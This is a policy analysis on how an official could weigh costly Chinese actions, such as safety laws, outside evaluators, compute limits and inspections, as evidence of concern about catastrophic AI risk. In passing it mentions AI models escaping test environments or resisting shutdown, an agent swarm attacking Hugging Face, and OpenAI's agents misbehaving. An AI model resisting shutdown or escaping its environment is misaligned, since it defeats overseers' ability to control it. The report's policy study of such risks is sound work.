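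Such a law could also make China's diplomacy more believable. American officials have little reason to trust Chinese speeches about human control of AI while Chinese developers disclose less about dangerous capabilities than their American competitors. If Beijing imposed on its own companies the precautions it recommends to the world, sceptics would have to explain why it had accepted the burden. An American administration would find it harder to dismiss a Chinese offer of talks.

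But a law costs little if nobody enforces it. Suppose full enforcement would cost the Chinese state 8 units and being believed to be concerned is worth 4. An unconcerned government would not pass a law that it had to enforce fully, because it would lose 4. If it could enforce the law only a quarter of the time and still be believed, the cost would fall to 2 and it would gain 2. In this example, the law distinguishes a concerned government from an unconcerned one only if outsiders can tell that China enforces it more than half of the time.

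Companies face a similar calculation. If holding back a model for two months would cost a developer $30 million in sales, a $1 million fine would not stop the release, even if the fine were guaranteed. According to research cited by Zhang and colleagues, the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially. Eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published the frameworks they promised.

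China's record on missile exports strengthens the objection. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) describes how China promised in 1988 to stop selling Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran, then helped Iran build its own version. China later agreed to follow the main international guidelines on missile exports, but not the annex that lists components and technologies. Its companies could therefore keep selling missile equipment to Iran without technically breaking a commitment. A safety law could have similar gaps. For example, if it used the draft export controls' threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, it would not yet cover any Chinese model.

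A small fine would matter less in China than in California, because the Chinese regulator can also keep a chatbot off the market. Beijing enforces its content rules, so it could enforce this law too. The official should therefore treat the law's passage as weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, and wait to see how the regulator handles the first hard case. If the regulator publicly penalised a leading company for ignoring its own safety policy, the ratio for the law and the penalty together might be 3, and only then would the law help China's diplomacy much.

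### Telling other governments about incidents

Setting deadlines for reporting AI incidents would reveal little about China's concern if it kept the reports to itself. A legal duty to notify affected foreign governments would be costlier for both companies and the state. It would also constrain Beijing more than the existing channel does, because officials could no longer decide case by case whether to send a warning.

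The main difficulty is keeping such a practice going. China reported its arms imports and exports to a United Nations register every year until 1998. According to Gill and Medeiros, it stopped to protest the United States' listing of American military exports to Taiwan. The register also shows how outsiders can check such reports. Some Chinese arms transfers were missing from China's submissions but appeared in those of other countries. Similarly, a foreign hospital or bank attacked by a Chinese AI agent would know whether Beijing had reported the attack.

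### Evaluators inside leading companies

Outside evaluators working at Alibaba or DeepSeek could examine models before release, and also models used only internally, which current filing rules don't cover. The companies would lose some secrecy and might fear that evaluators would take ideas to competitors.

If the evaluators were state employees, the Party would gain another way to watch private companies, which even a government unconcerned about AI risk would like. Outsiders might also be unable to see the evaluators' work. According to Asia Society, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear proliferation risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. Such tests may be very thorough, but a foreign government cannot learn much from knowing that they take place.

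Allowing evaluators to publish criticism without permission would be better evidence of concern, because Beijing would give up some control over what the world knows about its companies. The official could look for reports that embarrassed a company and check whether the evaluators who wrote them kept their access afterwards.

### Holding back a leading model

In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI's memo. Beijing would be acting on that principle if a regulator blocked a finished Chinese model because it had failed a test for loss of control. The developer would lose sales, and the state would lose ground to American competitors. If the model was open-weight, the state would also lose some of the foreign developers who might have built on it.

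Delaying a model brings few side benefits, but a delay can have many causes. The model may have performed worse than expected, the company may be short of chips, or censors may have objected to the model's political output. An unexplained delay is therefore almost worthless as evidence of concern. The official would want the regulator to name the test that the model failed, and she would want outsiders to be able to compare the corrected version with earlier results. Cancelling the model would cost more than delaying it but would be harder to verify, because people outside the company might never see what China had given up.

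### Limiting the largest training runs

A limit on training compute is a costly signal only if companies would otherwise exceed it. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow every training run that Chinese companies are known to have done, while a limit of 10²⁵ would prohibit runs as large as some they have already done. Much of the harm from the lower limit would fall on the state, through slower economic growth and weaker military technology.

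While China is behind, agreeing to a joint pause would be poor evidence of concern, and accepting a limit alone would be much better evidence. But a limit on China alone might not reduce the risk much, in which case v is small. A concerned government could reasonably refuse to act alone and still support a joint limit.

Either kind would be difficult to verify. Patell and Guest point out that an observer has to be confident both that the known AI systems are what their owners claim and that no powerful systems exist in secret. Ruling out secret systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the country.

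### Foreign inspection of data centres

Foreign inspectors could do some of this tracking. They would also learn how much computing power China has, where it is, and whether any chips were imported in breach of American export controls. The armed forces would probably object most strongly. A government unconcerned about AI risk would gain little by accepting inspectors unless it could inspect American data centres in return, which might be very useful to the country that was behind in AI.

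Devices built into the chips could reveal or restrict how companies use them, without foreigners having to inspect the building. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

### Scoring the seven acts

The ratios in this table are rougher than those for acts that China has already taken, because so much depends on the details.

| Act | Cost and who pays | Side benefit | Visibility | Reversibility | Relevance | Likely senders and ratio |
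|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results | Small: companies' reputations | Advertising | High for open-weight models | Easy to stop, but published scores remain | High | Both types: 1.3, or 2 if leading companies fail |
| Law like SB 53 | Small if unenforced, moderate otherwise: companies, then growth | Image abroad, more control over companies | Text public, enforcement less so | Slow to repeal, easy to ignore | High | Both types on passing: 1.5. After a hard case: 3 |
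| Notifying foreign governments | Moderate: companies and the state | Foreign warnings in return | Partial: victims can check | Easy: China can stop reporting | High if it covers loss of control | More often concerned: 2 |
| Outside evaluators | Moderate: company secrets, state control of information | Surveillance of companies | High only if they can publish | Easy: China can withdraw access | High | Both types if state staff: 1.3. If independent: 3 |
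| Holding back a leading model | Large: the developer and the state | Few, but other causes are common | Low unless the regulator names the failed test | Lost months are gone | High | Mostly concerned, if explained: 6. Unexplained: about 1 |
| Compute limit | Very large if it binds: the state | A joint limit also slows the leader | Low without tracking of chips | Easy to break in secret | High | Alone and binding: 8. Joint: 1.5 |
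| Foreign inspection | Very large: military and state secrecy | Access to American sites, if mutual | High at declared sites | China can expel inspectors but not recover secrets | High if inspectors can check training | Perhaps neither type. Alone: 10. Mutual: 3 |

If the official initially put the probability that China is concerned at 30%, a well-documented decision to hold back a leading model would raise her estimate to about 72%, and one-sided inspection would raise it to about 81%. She is much less likely to see inspection, because its cost may well exceed the upper limit of the separating condition.

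### The nuclear test ban of 1996

China has accepted a painful limit on an important technology before, when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. China kept testing during the negotiations, then signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, only the United States, as host, signed earlier.

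The treaty was a larger concession for China than for the countries that had tested more. China had conducted 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000. The Acronym Institute reports that the United States also had a $4 billion plan to maintain its weapons with laboratory experiments and simulations. Gill and Medeiros describe the signature as the first time China agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons under verifiable conditions. Earlier agreements it had joined, such as those on Antarctica and outer space, did not really limit its arsenal. China's military scientists had deep reservations about the test ban treaty.

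In *Social States* (2008), a study of China's behaviour in international security institutions, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston treats the decision as a puzzle because, he argues, the treaty constrained China's development of new warheads without bringing a matching gain in power. In his explanation, China's diplomats wanted to avoid condemnation by other governments and preserve the country's image as a responsible major power, while the limits on warheads fell on the armed forces. According to Ambrosetti's (2010) review, Johnston conducted more than 120 interviews for the book with Chinese and foreign officials and experts.

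If Johnston is right, the signature was costly but showed little about whether China feared nuclear testing or an arms race, because China's leaders highly valued other governments' approval (a large b in the separating condition).

Other scholars emphasise more tangible pressure. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had frozen its grants to China in 1995 in protest, and after another Chinese test in July 1996 it considered suspending low-interest loans, which made up most of its official funding. After China signed, the two governments began negotiating a new loan package worth about $5.3 billion. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site, also complained. Gill and Medeiros conclude that international pressure and a bitter internal debate largely drove the decision to sign.

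Ambrosetti doubts that reputation and material power can be separated as neatly as Johnston's argument requires. A government's standing affects what resources it can obtain, and powerful states help decide who faces international disapproval. On this view, China did gain something material, though an outsider would struggle to measure it.

How much China gave up by signing the test ban is also disputed. The Japan Times commentary *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999) suggested that China signed because it expected a technical breakthrough that would let it stop testing. Arnett, writing for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, called China's acceptance a watershed but thought that improving missiles and other delivery systems had become more important than improving warheads. According to the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, the researcher Hui Zhang found in a 2026 book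 on Chinese nuclear testing that China's warheads were further advanced by 1996 than most American analysts had thought. If so, China gave up less than Johnston believed, and outsiders were still correcting their estimates 30 years later.

Suppose an observer in 1996 had estimated that signing the nuclear test ban treaty would cost China 8 and bring a reward of 4, with no side benefits. She would have concluded that China valued an end to testing at 4 or more. But if aid, reputation and relief from protests were in fact worth 9, China would have signed even if it placed no value on ending tests. Perhaps 50% of governments that feared nuclear testing would have signed in China's position, compared with 30% of governments that did not fear it. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.7, so signing would be weak evidence that China feared testing, despite the sacrifice.

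Officials interpreting Chinese restraint on AI should therefore estimate the pressure on Beijing as carefully as the cost. In 1996 almost every government wanted China to stop testing nuclear weapons. China refused to sign the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Johnston also discusses, and Ambrosetti thinks pressure was weaker there because the negotiations took place outside the usual intergovernmental forums. Today China faces little international pressure to limit its frontier models, and the American president opposes global rules on AI. If China accepted a binding compute limit now, pressure would explain that decision less well than it explains China's acceptance of the test ban. An American offer of chips in return would weaken the inference that China acted out of concern.

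The official should also consider what China has already said. The Acronym Institute points out that China argued in the negotiations for a ban on explosions of any size. When the United States accepted this position, Beijing had no public option but to agree. Xi's statements about human control could have a similar effect if Washington proposed a specific measure based on them.

China has not ratified the nuclear test-ban treaty, and neither has the United States. The treaty has never entered into force, so nobody can demand the short-notice inspections it provides for, as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* explains. In 2026 the Trump administration accused China of secretly conducting a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The test-ban organisation replied that the two seismic events its network recorded that day were far below the size of explosion it can reliably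 detect. The network therefore cannot rule out a small test, although Small Wars Journal (2026) took the reply as proof that there had been none. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* adds that the accusation came days after the last major US–Russian treaty limiting nuclear arsenals expired, and raises the question of what Washington gained by making it then.

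Even so, 30 years without a confirmed Chinese test are better evidence of restraint than the signature was, because China accepted the disadvantages of not testing year after year. A compute limit would also take time to become convincing, and it would need a way to resolve suspicions about training runs just above the limit.

### Why small steps may work better than one large act

The most convincing acts in the table are also the ones that could hurt China most if the United States took advantage of them. Suppose a concerned Chinese government opened all its large data centres to American inspectors, and would gain 9 if Washington responded in kind but lose 12 if Washington only exploited the information. If the two outcomes are equally likely, China expects to lose 1.5, so it refuses even though it is concerned.

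Now suppose China can divide the act into three equal steps and stops as soon as Washington fails to respond. A concerned government gains 3 from each step that Washington reciprocates and loses 4 if Washington does not. Each response makes China more confident about the next, so its estimate of the chance that Washington will reciprocate rises from 50% to 75% and then to 90%. The first step alone has an expected loss of 0.5, but if Washington reciprocates, China can take further steps with better odds. The whole sequence has an expected value of about 1, so a concerned government begins it. An unconcerned government that gains only 1 from each reciprocated step would expect to lose about 1.4, so it does not.

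In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy of this kind, which he called GRIT, for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction". A government announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise from its rival, and invites a response. It keeps enough weapons to defend itself throughout and makes larger concessions only if the rival reciprocates. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests.

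Osgood mainly wanted to reduce tension. Kydd, whose theory of reassurance explains how states can learn whether to trust each other, shows why the steps must not be too small. An untrustworthy state may make a trivial concession to win trust that it can exploit later. If the first step in the example risked a loss of only 0.5, the unconcerned government would expect to gain 0.25 from it and take it too. The step has to be small enough for a concerned government to survive a betrayal, but large enough to deter a government that is only pretending to be concerned.

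Reciprocity also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because China may act partly to win American concessions. If the United States responded to each Chinese step by slowing its own companies, and China were behind, China would have a strong reason to continue whether or not it was worried about catastrophe. Early exchanges should therefore involve things that barely affect who is ahead, such as information about accidents.

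### A three-step example

Asia Society expects any progress between the two countries to start with narrow measures on risks they both recognise, such as cyber attacks and the misuse of biology. It thinks biological and nuclear dangers may be the easiest place to begin, since neither government wants terrorists to acquire such weapons. Cyber attacks are more sensitive because the two countries spy on each other.

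In the first step, Beijing announces a date by which it will publish biological-misuse tests of five leading Chinese models, and publishes them even though two models fail. This embarrasses the companies but risks little for the state, because outsiders could already test the open-weight models themselves. Washington responds by publishing equivalent results from CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models. That would require a political decision, because administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its evaluation reports, according to Asia Society.

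If this first step has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the official's estimate rises from 30% to about 39%.

China then requires its companies to report any incident in which a model escapes its test environment or resists shutdown, and it sends Washington a summary within three days. Washington does the same for American companies. China now risks more, because American politicians could quote the summaries to argue for new chip controls. If they did, Beijing would probably stop sending them. Suppose instead that the exchange lasts a year and includes a report of a serious failure at a leading Chinese company. A further ratio of 2 raises the estimate to about 56%.

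In the third step, a new Chinese model fails a loss-of-control test whose method both governments have accepted. The Chinese regulator names the test and holds the model back for 90 days. Evaluators from a third country confirm that the developer has corrected the fault, so American officials do not need access to the model's weights. Washington has promised to treat an American model the same way. Because this promise gives China something to gain from holding the model back, the step gets a ratio of about 3, compared with 6 for a similar decision that China took alone. The estimate rises to about 79%.

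The official can multiply these ratios only if she estimates each one given the earlier steps. A government that has published its failures and reported its accidents is more likely to take the next step, whether or not it is concerned.

The sequence can also break down. If Washington ignored the first set of test results, Osgood would advise Beijing to take another small step anyway, since one unanswered gesture can easily look like propaganda. If China completed the first two steps and then released the failed model, the official would have to lower her estimate. If 40% of concerned governments that had come this far would release the model, and 80% of unconcerned ones would, the release would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Her estimate would fall from 56% to about 39%, the same as after the first step.

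## What the absence of costly actions shows

As far as outsiders can tell, China had taken none of these seven acts by early December 2026. It is tempting to conclude that Beijing would have acted if it were worried. The conclusion follows only if four things are true:

1. China could have done something that noticeably reduced the risk.
2. To a concerned government, the act would have been worth its cost.
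3. A concerned government would have acted by now.
4. Outsiders would have noticed.

All four are plausible for a measure that requires little sacrifice, such as a compulsory test for biological misuse, although regulators may run such tests in private. They are much less plausible for a limit on computing power, which a concerned government could have several reasons to refuse. But the official could use these reasons to explain away any lack of action unless she asks what other evidence she should see if they are true.

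### Four reasons to hold back

**The danger may lie in American laboratories.** The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and China's at 15%. A Chinese leader who expects the next disaster to start at an American company gains little safety by delaying Alibaba's next model. If he thinks four-fifths of the danger comes from American companies, Chinese restraint alone can remove at most one-fifth of it. He may also prefer to wait because, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues, an American slowdown would slow China too.

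Such a leader should still defend his country against American models, and there are signs of this. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and threaten China's critical infrastructure. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he was referring to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. But Chen also worried about "ideological security", which a government unconcerned about catastrophic risk would also want to protect. And even if the danger comes from American models, that doesn't justify leaving Chinese open-weight models untested for help with biological weapons, since terrorists can download those models too.

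**Restraint may deepen China's disadvantage.** A safety test that needs a fixed amount of computing power uses five times as large a share of China's capacity as of America's. The gap in chips may also be growing. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites a projection that China's Huawei would supply 4% as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

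If scarce chips are the obstacle, we would expect Beijing to avoid measures that delay training, accept those that use few chips, such as making companies publish failed tests, and want more chips. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, but that Beijing has avoided buying it in order to develop its own industry. The shortage is therefore partly China's choice.

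**Beijing may expect Washington not to believe it.** A concerned government that expected disbelief would skip costly signals to Americans and take domestic precautions that are worthwhile whether or not anyone notices. This explanation fits the evidence worst, because China has done nearly the opposite. Its leaders have spoken repeatedly at summits about human control, while its binding rules barely address catastrophic risk.

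**The Chinese government may see the danger as distant.** If so, we would expect it to prepare now and speed up as warning signs appear. It has published frameworks, started work on standards and paid for some research, so this explanation fitted well in 2024. It fits less well after September 2026, when TC260 treated several of the dangers as already present in its latest framework. If the government accepts that assessment, it can't justify waiting much longer on the grounds that the danger is distant.

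| Reason for holding back | What a concerned China should still do | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| The danger lies in American laboratories | Defend against American models, test its own open-weight ones | Warned about American models, required no weapons test |
| Restraint deepens its disadvantage | Take steps that use few chips, accept more chips | Required no publication of failed tests, avoided the H200 |
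| Washington would not believe it | Act at home without publicity | Spoken often abroad, regulated little at home |
| The danger is distant | Prepare, then speed up | Prepared, but has yet to turn the preparation into binding rules |

These explanations can all be partly true, and together they account well for the absence of actions that would require major sacrifices from Beijing. Suppose that by now 10% of concerned governments in China's position, and 2% of unconcerned ones, would have accepted foreign inspectors or a binding compute limit. The absence of both then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, which lowers a 30% probability of concern to 28%. The missing test for biological misuse is stronger evidence against concern, with a ratio of 0.8, although running one would require much less of Beijing.

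### Beijing's reply to Dario Amodei

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Beijing condemned his proposal within two days. An American reader could easily conclude that Anthropic was worried about AI risk and the Chinese government was not.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to accelerate its own development and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July could soon cause catastrophic damage. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not propose halting training, and he wrote that countries could coordinate a slowdown without the United States giving up its lead.

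Amodei also proposed measures against China in the essay. He asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. He wanted to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission, a practice called distillation. He wrote that democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible".

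On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in response to a question about the essay that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry was harsher. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony".

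*Targeting China's AI*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, gave the fullest objection. It accepted that runaway technology endangers all humanity, but summarised Amodei's plan as choking off China first and negotiating with it afterwards. That summary is hostile, but the sequence would trouble even a government frightened of AI risk, because China would have less to bargain with by the time talks began. Chinese officials could also have found this sequence in a policy paper on competition with China, where Anthropic proposed to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" and suggested that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

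The separating condition explains why the condemnation reveals so little. Suppose China would lose 12 by slowing down while the chip restrictions stayed in place. With the earlier figures of 4 for being believed and 5 for the reduction in risk, even a concerned government would gain only 9, so concerned and unconcerned governments alike would refuse. The reward for being believed was probably smaller than 4 in this case, because Washington had made no offer and Amodei, who runs a company, could promise nothing on its behalf.

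China's silence about the outside evaluators is a little more informative, because Chinese companies could admit evaluators whatever happened to the chip restrictions. Beijing could have asked Alibaba and DeepSeek to admit them while attacking the rest of the essay. It did not, and it has not proposed outside evaluators since. If 95% of unconcerned governments and 85% of concerned ones would have responded as Beijing did, the likelihood ratio is about 0.9, which lowers a 30% estimate that Beijing is concerned to about 28%.

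### An offer that would tell the types apart

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricts China's access to computing power. One answer came from Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai, who told NDTV that China would like the United States to remove its "containment measures", including export controls. But even a government unconcerned about catastrophic risk would accept almost any safety agreement that came with advanced chips. Amodei's terms were so bad for China, and Jiang's would be so good, that its government would reject the first and accept the second whether or not it was concerned.

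A better offer would leave the two countries' relative positions roughly where they are, but such an offer is hard to design. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a commentator's blog post, suggests that the two governments limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add. If each country may add 15 units, then using the shares of computing capacity above as a rough guide, the American total rises from 75 to 90 and the Chinese from 15 to 30. The American advantage shrinks from five to one to three to one, which an unconcerned China would welcome. If each may instead add 20%, the totals are 90 and 18 and the advantage stays at five to one. An unconcerned China might still agree if it expected to fall further behind without a deal, as the projection for Huawei implies.

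Washington could learn more by offering China a choice. Suppose it offers either looser chip controls, worth 8 to any Chinese government, or an agreement under which both countries hold back models that fail the same safety tests. The agreement is worth 3 to China for restraining American companies and 4 for building trust. A government unconcerned about catastrophic risk therefore values the agreement at 7 and chooses the chips. A concerned government adds 5 for the reduction in risk, values the agreement at 12, and chooses it. Washington would have to be willing to hand over the chips, which is an obvious drawback. It could limit the damage by first offering a few thousand chips or an agreement covering one kind of test, although Beijing might then choose with the next offer in mind.

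### Applying the same test to Washington

If the test is sound, a Chinese official should be able to apply it to the United States. In 2026, she would find few costly signals from the federal government.

Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that required careful management, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation’ of AI* (2026) notes that he usually rejects global rules on the grounds that they could hold the US back in its race with China. In September he had described calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy".

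That month Trump and the heads of six technology companies also signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to "self-police". It deserves about the same ratio, 1.1, as the Chinese companies' safety commitments. The safety laws of California and New York do bind developers, but state legislatures wrote them, not the federal government.

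Companies took the most costly American actions of the year. After its own agents misbehaved, OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, according to the Associated Press, and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. As with Tencent and Moonshot, these decisions are evidence about the US government only to the extent that officials caused them.

The Chinese official would also have to weigh Trump's denials. If 20% of concerned presidents and 60% of unconcerned ones would publicly dismiss the danger as he has, the likelihood ratio is one third. That would lower a 30% estimate that Washington is concerned to about 13%, and she would probably label Washington unconcerned.

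That label is defensible, because Trump has said repeatedly that he will not give up the American lead. He may have tactical reasons for saying so, since admitting fear would weaken his position in talks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of Shenzhen, he also called for cooperation on "super intelligence". But the label describes one administration, and a Chinese official who applied it to the whole country would overlook the states, the companies and the next election. Treating the leadership's view as the country's is a smaller mistake in China's case, because the leadership's domestic rivals and critics have much less freedom to act. Even so, Chinese scientists and companies do not all share its priorities.

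The Biden administration is a more useful check because it is usually considered to have worried about these risks. In October 2023 it ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. It also founded a safety institute. It never capped training, admitted foreign inspectors or blocked a model's release, even though the United States was well ahead. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

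If the Biden administration, which was concerned and had a comfortable lead, took none of the costly actions, their absence in China proves very little. But the administration did impose a cheap, relevant duty on American companies, and Beijing has imposed no public equivalent on Chinese companies. An American official can fairly hold that against China. One administration is a small sample, but its record supports giving more weight to the absence of cheap measures than to the absence of costly ones.

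### How observers read signals

The analysis so far has assumed that the official notices every act and weighs it correctly. Research on real observers gives her reasons to distrust her own estimates.

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compares how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's intentions when Britain faced Nazi Germany and when the Carter and Reagan administrations faced the Soviet Union. She argues that leaders rely on vivid information, especially their impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies concentrate on what they are trained to measure, above all military capabilities. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev in large part because of their conversations. An American president may likewise overlook China's safety rules and judge Xi sincere after a warm meeting. An intelligence agency may overlook them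 too if it counts Chinese chips and models and concludes only that China is catching up.

Costly signals do have some effect on politicians. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon presented a hypothetical international dispute to members of Israel's parliament and to members of the public. They report that tied hands (public threats) and sunk costs (military mobilisation) both made a country seem more resolved. But the politicians differed considerably in how credible they found the same signal. These differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience, so a veteran would not necessarily read a signal better than a novice. Like Quek's experiment, this one tested threats, not promises of caution.

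Evidence on Chinese reassurance comes from a survey experiment in *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston 2026). In December 2022, Lin and Ralston surveyed 1,270 American foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects. The experts included 255 people who had held policy posts under Presidents George W. Bush, Obama or Trump. Everyone read that China's foreign minister had said worries about the programme in Africa were overstated. One group read only this, while the others also read one of three reasons: that China was waiving and restructuring African debts, that the programme benefited everyone, or that criticism of it was a double standard. Respondents then rated the threat to American interests from 0 to 6.

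| What respondents read | Main effects on perceived threat |
|---|---|
| China is waiving debts (costly signal) | Down by 0.50 among think-tank researchers |
| Everyone gains | Down by about 0.5 among Republican, security and East Asia experts |
| Criticism is a double standard (appeal to fairness) | Up by about 0.23 among policymakers and the public |

None of the three messages reassured the policymakers as a group, and they started out the most worried, by 0.82 to 1.07 points. If they were divided evenly, only about 64 read each version, so the survey could have missed a small effect. It also tested a minister's description of debt relief, which is less convincing than debt relief that an expert can check. Nobody has shown that Americans would respond the same way to Chinese acts on AI.

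China responded to the accusations of distillation by complaining of a "double standard", the kind of argument that made American policymakers more suspicious in the survey. If Beijing did send a costly signal, the people with the most influence over American policy might be the hardest to persuade. China's leaders may know this, which would give them less reason to send one.

Each side can misread the other. Carla Freeman and Andrew Scobell, who studied the crisis over Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, say in Kuo's interview *China-US Policy Signaling and Perceptions* that Americans tended to treat Chinese actions as separate moves, while the Chinese searched American statements for a strategy. Even after the presidents spoke by telephone that July, the Chinese side thought Biden had agreed that Pelosi would not go, while some American experts thought he had made clear that he would not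 stop her. The reply to Amodei fits this description, since the commerce ministry treated one executive's essay as American policy. An American who views Chinese actions separately could miss a series of small precautions because none of them is impressive alone.

Overconfidence makes these errors worse. Lin and Ralston cite a study by Jeffrey Friedman in which national security officials judged how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 58% of the time, so the real odds were about 1.4 to 1, not 9 to 1. The official should be especially wary of any likelihood ratio far from 1, including those in this report. Before Trump and Xi meet in Miami, she can also write down what she would expect the Chinese government to do there if it were concerned and if it were not, which would make it harder to fool herself.
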